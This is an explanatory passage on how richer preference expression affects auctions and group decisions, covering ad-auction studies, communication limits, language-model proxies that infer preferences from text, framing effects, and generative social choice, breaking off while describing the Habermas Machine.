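Search advertising shows that letting people say only a little more may be enough. In the 2000s, the usual auction took one bid from each advertiser for a search term. The highest bidder got the top position, the next highest got the second, and so on. This works well if everyone wants to be as high as possible. But some advertisers prefer the middle of the page, because people who click there are more likely to buy, and they can't express that preference with a single bid.

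In *Methodology for Designing Reasonably Expressive Mechanisms with Application to Ad Auctions*, Benisch, Sadeh and Sandholm used simulations to compare the usual ad auction with one that also took a separate bid for the top position. Each auction had four advertisers. On average, half were "brand" advertisers, who wanted the top position, and half were "value" advertisers, who generally preferred the middle. Click rates, taken from industry figures, ran from 10% for the top position to 5.74% for the fourth.

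With one bid, the upper bound on efficiency was more than 30% below the maximum when a sale was worth little, and about 10% below it when a sale was worth a lot. Each click cost the advertiser $1 to serve, so at $35 a sale, a click paid for itself only if more than one visitor in 35 bought something. At $150 a sale, one in 150 was enough, and being in the wrong position mattered less. With the second bid, the bound was close to the maximum at every sale value.

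The researchers also had the simulated advertisers follow a simple rule. With one bid, they bid what the top position was worth to them, even if they preferred a lower one. With two, they also bid what the second position was worth. Efficiency was lower under this rule, but the extra bid raised it by a similar amount. In the case where value advertisers wanted the middle of the page, efficiency rose from below 75% to about 85%, while the bound rose from at most 85% to over 95%. The extra bid removed almost all the loss that the form made unavoidable, but not the loss from unsophisticated bidding. The preferences were synthetic, and Benisch and colleagues warn against reading too much into them. Still, the second bid helped because it let advertisers express what they differed on, much as a single well-chosen bit can greatly improve a ballot.

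### When shorter messages work better

The economist Paul Milgrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same auctions. Suppose shop A values the top position at 10 and the second at 6, while shop B values them at 6 and 4. Each can bid separately for each position and pays the highest losing bid for the one it wins. If A bids 10 for the top position only and B bids 4 for the second only, there are no losing bids, so both pay nothing. The seller earns nothing, and this is an equilibrium because neither shop gains by changing its bids. B could take the top position only by outbidding A, and would then pay 10 for something it values at 6. If entering a bid costs even a little, this is the only equilibrium, because neither shop will pay to enter a bid it expects to lose.

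With one bid per shop, B can't bid for the second position without also bidding for the first, so its bid sets a price for A and the seller earns something. *Simplified Mechanisms with an Application to Sponsored-Search Auctions* (Milgrom, 2008) shows that the simpler auction removes the equilibria with the lowest revenue and adds no new ones.

His general condition for a safe simplification is "outcome closure", which requires that when everyone else uses short messages, a participant can do as well with some short message as with any long one. This ensures that simplifying creates no new equilibria. Suppose an equilibrium with only short messages were no longer an equilibrium once long ones were allowed. Someone could then gain by switching to a long message. By outcome closure, some short message would serve her at least as well, so she could already have gained by switching to that one,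 and the original was not an equilibrium.

*Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design* (Dütting, Fischer and Parkes, 2011) explains how both sides can be right. Milgrom assumes complete information, so bidders know one another's values. Shops A and B need this knowledge to settle on their free positions, and bidders need it to find the good equilibrium when the form is short. Benisch and colleagues allow values to be private but mostly leave aside the bad equilibria that a richer form might permit.

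The one-bid auction loses most of its advantage if bidders know nothing about one another's values. Dütting and colleagues look for an efficient equilibrium in which each bidder's strategy stays best whatever the others' values are. The one-bid auction has no such equilibrium when there is more than one position and more than two bidders. The fully expressive auction with a truthful payment rule does have one. If advertisers value positions in proportion to the useful clicks each position brings, every such equilibrium produces the same payments as honest bidding, which also removes the zero-revenue trap.

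People also need to say less when they know one another's preferences. Dütting and colleagues prove that in an auction of many items with *n* bidders who know one another's values, *n* bids from each are enough to preserve every equilibrium of the full auction, however many items are for sale. Friends planning a trip may likewise know enough about each other to get by with short messages. Millions of voters don't know each other that well, so the case for richer messages is stronger in large groups, where those messages are also hardest to handle.

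Short forms can also give power to whoever designs them. Suppose an auctioneer sells thirty items in five fixed lots of six, and five bidders each want a different item, worth 1 to them. If the auctioneer puts those five items in different lots, every bidder can get what she wants and the total value is 5, but if they are all in the same lot, only one bidder can and the total is 1. Dütting and colleagues use a construction of this kind to show that two equally simple forms can produce very different results.

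### The cost of saying more

People have to understand a richer procedure before they can benefit from it. Even the one-bid advertising auction confused its operator, Google, which wrongly told advertisers that bidding their true value was always their best strategy, according to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024). Pycia and Troyan (2023) point out that a procedure that does reward honesty still works as planned only if participants understand that it rewards honesty.

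The amount to say can also grow exponentially with the number of items. Thirty items form 2³⁰ − 1 (1,073,741,823) packages, and a bidder who valued one per second would need 34 years. A law with thirty optional clauses has just as many versions, plus the one with none of those clauses. *The Promise and Problems of (Auction) Market Design* (Milgrom, 2009) gives the example of an American auction of 1,132 radio licences, in which a complete report would contain 2¹¹³² numbers.

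Bidders can avoid pricing each package separately if their preferences have a simple structure. A supplier who names a price for each of thirty items and offers 10% off any order of at least twenty items has used 32 numbers to price every package. CombineNet's richer bidding language worked partly because it let suppliers describe such patterns directly.

*The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves that any procedure that always finds the best way to divide *L* items between two people, whatever their preferences, must also find a price for each of the 2^*L* − 1 packages. The amount of communication needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of items, whether people fill in forms, answer questions or talk.

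Suppose, as a special case, that Ana and Ben are dividing thirty items. Each is satisfied with any sixteen and dissatisfied with any fourteen, but with fifteen it depends on which fifteen. There are 155,117,520 ways to give them fifteen each, and Ana's answer about one package reveals nothing about the others. Both can be satisfied only if there is a split in which she likes her half and he likes his, and there may be only one, or none. In the worst case, they have to exchange at least 155 million bits to find out.

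Accepting a good result instead of the best one doesn't always reduce the communication needed. With two bidders, selling everything as one lot to the higher bidder secures at least half of the maximum total value. *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Lindahl Prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2003) shows that guaranteeing more than half takes exponential communication. For some distributions of preferences, doing better than this sale on average does too. Finding the exact best division can also take exponential communication, even if each extra item is worth less to people the more they already have.

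### What prediction can save

Most of the burden in the thirty-item case is human effort. A phone can send 155 million bits, about 19 megabytes, in seconds, but no person could work out that many answers. A language model acting as a bidding proxy could ask Ana what she wants the items for and predict how she would value packages she has never considered. If she is furnishing one small room, a few sentences from her may rule out nearly all the packages.

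This saving depends on her preferences having a pattern that the model can recognise. If her values are arbitrary, her answers about some packages don't help predict the rest, and the model has to ask about those too. Nisan and Segal's result also applies to two AI proxies that know their owners perfectly but must negotiate with each other. They could easily handle thirty items, but in the worst case no network could carry the messages they would need for 1,132 licences. A central system that already knew everyone's values would avoid the negotiation, but it would still have to search for the best allocation.

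When predictions replace bidders' answers, the quality of the result depends on how accurate the predictions are. Suppose an AI's estimate of what a package is worth to either bidder is never off by more than 5. Its estimate of the total value of any division is then off by at most 10, so the division it picks is at most 20 worse than the best one, which is a small loss if the items are worth thousands. The organisers could easily ask both bidders what they think of the packages the AI chose for them, but proving that none of the billion alternatives was better might still require the exponential communication that the predictions were meant to avoid.

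## Turning plain-language descriptions into preferences

The third premise is that AI can learn detailed preferences without demanding much effort from people. Auctions and other allocation rules require numbers or rankings, which people find tiring to produce. Several research groups have therefore let people describe what they want in ordinary words, either by writing a paragraph or by answering an interviewer's questions. A language model then estimates how each person would score each option, and the organisers enter those scores into an existing rule as if the person had provided them directly.

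### From two sentences to three scores

Ana, Ben and Cal are applying for three jobs: park gardener, delivery driver and night packer in a warehouse. Ana writes: "I'd love to work outdoors, and I don't mind driving. Whatever happens, I have to be home at night for my son."

The model gives gardening, Ana's best job, a score of 1 and night packing a score of 0. It places driving between them using a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The method compares driving for certain with a gamble that gives Ana gardening with probability *p* and night packing otherwise. Her utility for driving is the *p* at which she wouldn't mind which she got. Even odds of working nights would be a terrible risk for her, so *p* has to be well above 0.5, and the model estimates 0.8. Ben and Cal both write that they want to work with plants and that anything else is just a wage, though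 they would rather not work nights. The model scores driving at 0.2 for each.

All three applicants rank the jobs in the same order, so a rule that uses only rankings can't distinguish between them. If they draw lots for who chooses first, each has a one-in-three chance of each job. Ana's expected utility is (1 + 0.8 + 0)/3 = 0.6, and Ben's and Cal's is 0.4. We can use the scores to find a better arrangement, in which Ana takes the driving job and the other two toss a coin for the gardening. Ana then gets 0.8, and Ben and Cal each get 0.5 on average. Everyone gains on their own scale, so we don't have to compare one person's utility with another's.

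In 1979, the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser designed a market that finds arrangements like this one. Everyone gets the same budget of tokens and buys chances of getting each job, at prices that match demand to supply. With one token each, the prices here are 2 for gardening, 1 for driving and 0 for nights. Ana buys the driving job outright, while Ben and Cal each buy half a chance of gardening. At these prices Ana would buy driving at any score above 0.5, so she would make the same choice whether a model scored it at 0.7 or 0.9. But a model that overlooked the sentence about her son might score it at 0.2, the same as Ben's score, and she could end up on the night shift.

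Scoring jobs one at a time takes too long when there are thousands of options. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives. In the first, a model turns a person's stated priorities into weights for attributes such as price and duration, and a weighted sum gives every option a score. The model then critiques the top-scoring option and adjusts the weights. In the second, a tournament, the model picks favourites from small random batches and then chooses among those. Jovine and colleagues tested both methods on flights, headphones and nearly 5,000 exam timetables, comparing the results with rankings by experienced people. The weights worked best when a weighted sum fitted the expert's ranking, but the fit was very poor in three of the five datasets. The tournament was more reliable across the datasets.

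People can also describe their preferences to an interviewer. *When and How to Ask* (2026) found that people preferred questions about features early in a conversation, such as whether they want to work outdoors, and questions about particular items later, when they had a clearer idea of what they wanted. In *Can AI interview?* (2026), Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues randomly assigned 41 university students to text-chat interviews with an AI or a trained non-expert human. Both kinds of interview lasted about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and got roughly 65% more text from the students. Some students skipped questions from the AI, but nobody skipped questions from a human. More text may not mean more information about preferences, but a large majority of respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) felt that an AI interview captured their views much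 better than a standard survey.

### Fifty tasks to rank

The largest test with real people is in Rusak, Manning and Horton's *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* (2025), which recruited 781 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant wrote a short paragraph for an imaginary friend who would choose Prolific tasks for them, and added what the friend should avoid. Participants then ranked 50 tasks, shown in random order, that paid $10 to $20 an hour and took 5 to 45 minutes.

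Most participants gave up on the ranking early. They moved their favourites to the top, sometimes moved a few they hated to the bottom, and left most of the rest where they had started. Fully sorting 50 randomly ordered items takes at least 39 moves on average, but the participants' final lists were only about 19 moves away from the starting order. Even when MBA students had days to rank 31 companies for a project that would take up their semester, many left their lists partly unsorted, although the problem was less severe.

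A written description of someone's preferences doesn't need to get longer as the list of options grows, and it can cover options that nobody has listed yet. For example, one participant wanted to avoid anything about animals after an upsetting task, and a model can apply that to next month's tasks without a new ranking. Text should therefore do better relative to rankings as lists grow, but Rusak and colleagues did not vary list length within either group, so they can't say at what length text becomes better. Ana could easily have ranked her three jobs herself, and the text helped only by showing how strongly she felt.

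The model scored the tasks with the same kind of gamble as in Ana's case, six at a time, because it sometimes returned the wrong number of scores for longer batches. Its rankings matched people's own far better than random orders did, and the match was closer for people who had made more moves (a correlation of −0.38 between moves and disagreement). Besides the text, the researchers gave the model each person's favourite task, taken from that person's ranking, with its score fixed at 1. The model therefore only had to find the worst task and place the others in between.

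They then simulated markets in which 50 people compete for 50 tasks, one each, under three rules:

- In random serial dictatorship, people take turns in random order and get the highest remaining task on their own ranking.
- In the Hylland-Zeckhauser market, the model's scores determine what each person buys.
- In the single-application game, each person applies for one task. If several want the same one, a lottery decides and the losers get nothing.

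Two days later, 704 participants came back and chose between the tasks that the three rules had assigned them, without knowing which rule had produced which task. In markets where people's rankings had little in common, about 45% chose the task from the single application, 35% the one from serial dictatorship, and 20% the one from the model-based market. In markets where many people wanted the same tasks, the single application's share fell to around 30% and the model-based market's rose considerably, but serial dictatorship came first.

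Rusak and colleagues conclude that people prefer the model-based matches when competition is heavy. Their results support a weaker claim, that the model's scores become more useful under competition, since the rule that used people's own half-finished rankings still did better. The study also always paired the model's scores with one rule and people's rankings with another, so it can't show how much the text itself contributed. Running serial dictatorship on the model's rankings as well would have separated the two effects. The test may also understate the text's value, because even in the crowded markets, two-thirds of participants were offered at least one of their top ten tasks, which they had ranked with care. A model should help most with the tasks in the middle, which most people hadn't sorted.

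### Fewer questions for simulated bidders

The other two main studies used no human participants, because they needed to know everyone's true preferences to measure mistakes. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) ran nine auctions with three simulated bidders each. Each auction offered six items, such as tablets and headphones, jams, or scooters, which makes 64 possible packages including the empty one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each bidder's tastes and answered questions as that bidder. A proxy bid on each bidder's behalf.

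The classical proxy asks only structured questions about whether the bidder is happy with a package at the current prices and, if not, which one she would prefer and what that one is worth to her. It needed about ten interactions per bidder to reach 75% of the highest possible total value. A language-model proxy that could also estimate the value of packages it hadn't asked about needed four. When it began with one open question about what the bidder wanted, it needed two, hence the figure of "five times fewer".

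A language model that only chose which structured questions to ask did no better than the classical proxy, so nearly all the saving came from inferring the value of packages that nobody had asked about. Inference is less useful for learning a bidder's values exactly. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid that starts with the language model and later switches to the classical method. It reached a good approximation much sooner than the classical proxy but needed about ten more interactions to learn the values exactly.

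These bidders were unusually easy to interview because their descriptions included dollar values for some packages and a procedure for working out the rest, which few real bidders could supply. The same model played both the bidder and the proxy, so the two may have shared assumptions about, for example, how much a stylus adds to a tablet's value. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave similar values when it read the same descriptions, so the result is less likely to depend on one company's model, but people might still disagree with both models.

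### Learning from a proxy that is often wrong

Some American business schools, including Wharton, assign courses with Course Match. Students score each course and can mark pairs that go well or badly together, but in laboratory tests they made little use of this feature and sometimes made errors. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues added a language model that reads a paragraph from the student and then answers about 300 questions on which of two timetables the student would prefer. The students were simulated. A program that reproduces the laboratory results generated their preferences and mistakes, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, turned each student's numerical preferences into a first-person description.

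The proxy answered correctly only about 72% of the time, and only about 60% without step-by-step reasoning. Soumalias and colleagues trained a second model on these answers to estimate how much the student would value any timetable. The ordinary training penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the second model gives to the proxy's answer. This penalty has no upper limit, so the model can be penalized heavily when it is confident and correct but the proxy was wrong. The researchers instead used (1 − *p^q*)/*q*, which can never exceed 2 when *q* = 0.5. With that *q* and a *p* of 0.0001, the penalty is 1.98 instead of the ordinary 9.2, so a few bad answers can't dominate the training.

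With this correction, students got timetables worth on average 19.3% more to them than the ones based on their forms alone. With the ordinary penalty, the gain was 8.3%. An earlier system that had students answer 20 such questions themselves produced a gain of 14.2%. About a quarter of the simulated students did worse with the proxy than without it. Every course had unlimited seats, so the study measures how well the system learned each student's tastes and leaves out competition for popular courses.

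In theory the correction works whenever the proxy is right more than half the time, but in experiments it needed a wider margin. Soumalias and colleagues replaced the proxy with one that made random mistakes at a chosen rate. At 70% accuracy, timetables improved by 26.5%, and at 60% by only 4.3%. At 55% they got 14% worse, because the wrong answers corrupted what the system had learned from the students' forms. The real proxy, at 72% accuracy, improved timetables less than the artificial one did at 70%, possibly because a language model's mistakes aren't random. If it interprets "practical" courses differently from the student, it will make the same mistake in every comparison where that matters, and asking more questions won't help.

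Both simulation studies used small models from 2024, and current models probably misread fewer descriptions. Soumalias and colleagues briefly tried OpenAI's more capable o1 model, which got over 80% of the comparisons right, but they stopped using it because of the price.

### How much comes from the text

A model can predict people's choices fairly well without any information about them, because people have a lot in common. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories that differed in income, longevity, working conditions and so on. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did. This makes random orders a weak baseline for the Prolific study, because a model that ignored the participants' paragraphs and put short,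 well-paid tasks first would probably also have beaten a random order.

*Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test, run at Spotify. It used a system, deployed to millions of users, that writes a prose profile of each listener. A language model had to rank five tracks, one of which the listener went on to play. A score of 1 means that the model always ranked that track first, and guessing would average about 0.46. The model scored 0.656 without a profile, 0.776 with the listener's own profile, and 0.477 with a randomly chosen stranger's. The profile clearly captured something about the individual listener, but more than half of the improvement over guessing came from general knowledge of what people listen to.

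When someone leaves things out, the typical person's tastes are a sensible guess, but they fit a person with unusual tastes badly, and she may not know what the model has filled in. Models also have their own biases. In an experiment with AI shopping agents described by Columbia Business School, Claude chose one brand of fitness watch nearly twice as often as the other models did, and replacing one version of Gemini with a newer one changed the market shares of several products. So two people who write the same paragraph could get different scores if different models read it.

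Ratings and past behaviour are the main alternative to text. Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, compared written profiles with a table of which users had interacted with which items. Text predicted preferences substantially better when there was little interaction history, and remained competitive as the history grew. A model could reduce a profile to a short table of features that kept most of its predictive value, which matters if people want to check what the system has inferred about them. The best predictions combined the text, the features and the interaction history.

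At Spotify, where most listeners have long histories, listening data alone was better than prose profiles for ranking future tracks, scoring 0.956 against 0.937 on the same scale. Combining them raised the score to 0.962, but only about 30% of users got better predictions from the combination than from listening data alone. Spotify's profiles are mostly summaries of the same listening data, so they can't contain much that the data lacks. A listener who writes her own description could add such information, for example that she plays lullabies only for her daughter.

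The Spotify system handled requests such as "more jazz" well but had trouble with "less electronic music". People often describe what they want by saying what they don't want, and a system that reads "no cameras" as an interest in cameras would be worse than a tick-box form. Free text may also favour people who write well. In the *Agentic Interactions* experiment, people wrote instructions for AI agents that bargained for them, and the results depended heavily on who had written the instructions.

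### Whether there is a preference to extract

The methods above assume that people have preferences before anyone asks about them. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that the way of asking can reverse the answer. They offered students pairs of gambles such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

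The two gambles are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many students chose the safer gamble when picking between them, but put a higher price on the riskier one when they valued each separately. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this every time they had chosen the safer gamble. The researchers later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The usual explanation is that people naming a price start from the size of the prize and don't adjust enough for the odds, while people choosing between gambles focus more on the odds. On this view, people partly construct their preferences as they answer.

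This is awkward for the three studies, because each asks in a different way. Huang and colleagues ask bidders what packages are worth, Soumalias and colleagues have people compare two timetables at a time, and Rusak and colleagues use the odds of a gamble. Even a perfect model of Ben could rank two options one way from his prices and the other way from his choices, because both rankings would match what Ben would have said.

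Watching what people do instead of asking them doesn't avoid the problem either. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps. The host infers that he wants more and refills the bowl, and the guest goes home wishing he had eaten fewer.

Some preferences stay the same however the question is worded, such as Ana's need to be home at night. Wording matters most for unfamiliar options and close trade-offs, which are what richer procedures would ask about. An AI interviewer consulting residents about buses might ask one, "Would you wait a bit longer to keep fares down?" and another, "Would you pay a bit more so nobody has to wait in the dark?" Both questions pose the same trade-off but steer residents toward opposite choices. Asking more questions also gives an interviewer more opportunities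 to steer answers this way.

If one model interviews everyone, it can skew every interview in the same direction. Suppose its wording raises the score of one bus plan by 0.05 for each of 1,000 residents. The plan's total rises by 50. If 1,000 separate interviewers each had a slant of that size in a random direction, the slants would mostly cancel out, and the total would typically move by only about 1.6.

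Defenders of AI interviews can fairly reply that ballots and menus frame choices too. The Prolific rankings are good evidence, since many tasks ended up in the middle of someone's list mainly because they had started there. A two-party ballot frames politics even more strongly by leaving out everything the parties agree on. But a ballot paper is public and the same for everyone, so campaigners can challenge its wording before the vote, and officials can vary the order of the names. Private interviews that differ from person to person are much harder to inspect.

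Interviews do have the advantage of catching contradictions. An interviewer could ask the same resident the bus question both ways, point out any conflict and ask which answer she stands by. Organisers could also assign different wordings at random and check whether the winning plan changes. If someone's answers still vary, organisers can record a range of scores instead of one number. If Ana's score for the driving job is between 0.6 and 0.9, she gets the same job whichever figure they use. If it is between 0.3 and 0.7, the figure they choose could change her job, so they need to ask her again.

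## Composing options that were not on the list

Knowing exactly what people want is of limited use if the group can choose only from a list written beforehand. The fourth premise is that AI can compose new options, and that people like them better than the ones already on the list. Participants can write options too. On the online platforms Polis and Remesh, which *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) surveys, they post short statements and rate one another's. But each participant sees only a small fraction of the statements, and may have no reason to write one that opponents could accept. A language model can read everybody's views and draft such a statement in seconds.

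The hard part is choosing among the endless statements a model could write. Generative social choice searches for a small set of statements, called a slate, that together represent a population. A system called the Habermas Machine searches for a single statement that the whole group can endorse.

### Two questions for a language model

Language models can write new options, but without the guarantees that voting theory offers for a fixed list. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) combine the two by having a voting procedure run the process and ask the model only two kinds of question, or "queries". They can then prove what the procedure achieves when the answers are right, and measure separately how good the answers are.

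A discriminative query asks how person *i* would rate a statement *α*. The correct answer is her actual rating, *uᵢ(α)*, which the model has to predict from what she has written. A generative query asks for a new statement. It takes a group *S* and a number *r*, and returns the statement whose *r*-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible:

GEN(*S*, *r*) = the *α* that maximises the *r*-th highest of the ratings *uᵢ(α)* for *i* in *S*.

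The search covers every statement anyone could write on the topic. The number *r* sets how many people the statement has to appeal to. With *r* = 1, the query returns one person's ideal statement, even if everyone else hates it. When *r* equals the size of the group, the query returns the statement whose lowest rating from any member is as high as possible.

### When a slate is representative

If *n* people share a slate of *k* statements, each statement should represent about *n/k* of them. A group of that size whose members agree with one another therefore has a claim to a statement. Fish and colleagues turn this into a condition called balanced justified representation. A slate *W* meets it if we can match each person *i* to a statement *ω(i)* on the slate, with equal numbers for each statement (give or take one for rounding), so that no group *S*, statement *α* and rating *θ* satisfy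 all of the following:

- |*S*| ≥ *n/k*
- *uᵢ(α)* ≥ *θ* for everyone in *S*
- *uᵢ(ω(i))* < *θ* for everyone in *S*

If a group is big enough to deserve a statement and all its members rate the same statement at *θ* or higher, at least one of them must get a statement they rate at *θ* or higher.

The equal numbers keep the slate from misrepresenting how common each view is. If two people out of three agree and the third disagrees, a slate with one statement for the pair and two for the dissenter would pass without the balance requirement, because everybody can find something they like. A reader would then think the dissenter's view was the more common one.

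The guarantee is modest, since it holds as soon as one member of the group gets a statement she rates at *θ*. A stronger condition would require that no group of *n/k* people all prefer some other statement to the ones they were assigned, but sometimes no slate can meet it. For example, six people might be choosing a slate of three statements, split into two trios that each have their own candidates A, B and C. In each trio, the first person gives A 2 points and C 1, the second gives B 2 and A 1, the third gives C 2 and B 1, and they give every other statement 0. Because the slate has only three places, at least one trio gets at most one of its own candidates. If that is A, the second and third members both prefer B, and two people are enough to break the condition because *n/k* is 2. The same happens with B or C.

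### Six residents and two statements

Fish and colleagues build the slate with a greedy process, which takes the best available statement in each round and never revises earlier choices. Each round starts with a generative query with *r* = *n/k* about the people not yet matched, and the process adds the resulting statement to the slate. It then matches that statement to the *n/k* people who rate it highest, removes them, and repeats with the rest.

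Suppose six residents are discussing their town centre and only three statements are possible. The residents rate each statement from 0 to 6.

| Statement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cars from the centre | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Keep the parking | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Study it further | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With a slate of two, *r* is 3. The third-highest rating is 5 for clearing cars, 5 for keeping the parking, and 3 for further study. The first two tie, so suppose the process picks "clear cars from the centre". It matches residents 1, 2 and 3 to that statement and removes them. Among residents 4, 5 and 6, the third-highest rating is also the lowest, which is 0 for clearing cars, 5 for keeping the parking, and 3 for further study. The process adds "keep the parking", and every resident now has a statement she rates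 5 or 6.

The three statements tie on average rating, so a rule that went by averages could not choose between them. A rule that maximised the lowest rating would pick "study it further", because its lowest rating is 3 and the other two statements each have a lowest rating of 0. If the council wants to know what residents think, this is a poor answer, since further study is nobody's favourite. A slate of "clear cars" and "study it further" would also fail the representation test. Residents 4, 5 and 6, who are half the town, all rate "keep the parking" at 5 or more but rate both statements on that slate at 3 or less.

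### What the theorems guarantee

If the model answers both kinds of query perfectly, the greedy process always produces a slate with balanced justified representation, and the number of steps stays manageable as the population grows. Any group of at least *n/k* people who all rate some statement at *θ* or more is still complete at the start of the first round in which the process removes one of its members. The generative query could therefore have returned the group's statement, whose *r*-th highest rating is at least *θ*. The statement it did return has an *r*-th highest rating at least as high, and everyone the process removed in that round rates it at *θ* or more. That includes at least one member of the group, which is all the condition requires.

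This assumes that a generative query can take in everybody at once, but a model can read only a limited amount of text. Fish and colleagues prove that if each generative query covers at most (*n/k*)(1 − 1/*k*) people, no process can guarantee representation, however many queries it makes. With 100 people and five statements, the limit is 16 people. There could be one statement that would please everybody and, for each set of 16 people, another that pleases only those 16. A query covering 16 people can correctly return their narrow statement, because it pleases them as much as the universal one does. Five narrow statements please at most 80 people. The remaining 20 or more are enough to deserve a statement, but they get none they like because the model never returned the universal one.

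For *n* people and *k* statements, queries about exactly *n/k* people can be sufficient, but the process may have to try an enormous number of different groups. Even if each query covers an eighth of the population, guaranteeing success takes at least (2/*k*)·*e*^(*n*/12*k*) queries. For 10,000 people and ten statements, that is about 3 × 10³⁵ queries, each covering 1,250 people.

Those populations are contrived, because each small set of people has a favourite statement that nobody else likes. Real opinions overlap more. Fish and colleagues measure how complicated opinions are with the VC dimension, a concept from the theory of machine learning. Here it is the size of the largest group in which, for every possible subset, some statement is rated above a threshold by everyone in that subset and nobody else in the group. If opinions differ along three scales, such as social, economic and religious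 attitudes, and people prefer statements close to their own position, the VC dimension is only 4.

If the VC dimension is a finite number *d*, the process can make its generative queries about random samples of people. Samples of the order of *k*⁴(*d* + log(*k/δ*)) people, where *k* is the length of the slate, are enough to achieve representation with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The sample size does not depend on the population *n*, so a sample big enough for a large city is also big enough for a country. Doubling the length of the slate multiplies the sample by at least sixteen. The model still has to predict every participant's rating of each chosen statement, but it can do that one person at a time.

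### A trial on abortion policy

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the process on American opinion about abortion, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models. They recruited 100 US residents whose gender and 2020 votes matched the population's. Participants answered four questions in their own words and summed up their view in three sentences. They also rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

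To test the discriminative queries, the researchers hid one rating at a time and had GPT-4o predict it from the rest of that person's answers. The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It did nearly as well (83.3%) when both ratings were of the same statement, so its accuracy did not come only from recognising which statements are popular.

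Generative queries were harder because GPT-4o was bad at working out which participants might agree with one another. The researchers instead used a clustering algorithm to find like-minded groups, had GPT-4o write a statement for each, and chose the draft with the best predicted ratings. They also compared GPT-4o's statements with participants' own three-sentence summaries in 1,000 random groups of four, judging each text by its lowest predicted rating in the group. A single generated statement beat all four members' summaries in 61% of the groups, compared with 20% expected by chance. The best of four generated statements did so in 79%. This is direct support for the idea that AI can write options people prefer to their own, except that GPT-4o predicted the ratings and the participants never saw the new statements.

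A new sample of 100 residents saw the final slate. It had three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it legal in cases of special hardship. The researchers matched each statement to 20 people, choosing the matches that gave the highest average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

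A simpler method did nearly as well, which makes the 84 less impressive. GPT-4o also wrote five statements from a single prompt containing everyone's answers, and 78 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings, compared with 84 for the full process. The average rating was 5.15, against 5.31 for the full process. Many people also already belong to a familiar camp on abortion, so five good summaries can cover most of the population. A question that people have hardly thought about would be a harder test.

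The full process did better on representation. The researchers looked for groups of people who would all have been better off with a statement from the other slate. The largest such group was five for the full process and nine for the single prompt, both below the 20 that would have been enough for a violation. This check covers only the other slate's five statements, so it can't prove that either slate was representative.

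### Word limits and wrong answers

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) relaxes two assumptions. The first is that organisers know how many statements they need. Organisers instead limit the total number of words, and the process divides those words among statements. If nine people out of ten hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, nine-tenths of the words go to the majority, in one statement or several.

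The second assumption is that the model answers perfectly. In practice, its predicted ratings may be wrong by up to *β* points. Its generated statements may also attract only a fraction *γ* of the supporters that the best statement would, receive ratings *δ* points lower from them, and compete only with statements up to a fraction *μ* of the permitted length. A modified process then gives a weaker guarantee. If a group is at least 1/(*γμ*) times the size normally needed to claim a statement, and all its members rate some statement at *θ* or higher, at least one member gets a statement that she rates no more than 2*β* + *δ* points below *θ*. The *β* counts twice because the model can overrate the statement she gets and underrate the one she should have got.

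With *β* = 1, *δ* = 1, *γ* = 0.8 and *μ* = 0.9, for example, the guarantee covers only groups at least 39% larger than normal, and even then every member may get a statement that she rates three points below *θ*. That is weak protection on a seven-point scale. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no process can improve on 2*β* + *δ*, or more than slightly on 1/(*γμ*), so better protection requires more accurate models. The average error of 0.93 in the abortion trial can't be used as *β*, because *β* is the largest error and some predictions were further off than the average.

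Boehmer and colleagues also built a working version, PROSE, which needs only ordinary text about each person and no questionnaire. They ran it on three sets of drug reviews, each from 80 patients, and on 41 residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. It scored higher than four simpler methods on all four datasets. One of these methods wrote five statements of any length, which made its slates two to three times as long but still left some people with a statement that hardly fitted them. The results were rated by GPT-4o with a different prompt, not by patients or residents, so the scores may include mistakes that the two prompts share.

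### The Habermas Machine

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named their system after him. Tantum Collins, whose case against ballots opened this debate, is one of the authors. The system acts as a mediator who talks to each side in private:

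1. About five participants each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
3. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and shows the group the winners.
4. The participants rank those statements themselves, which produces one winner.
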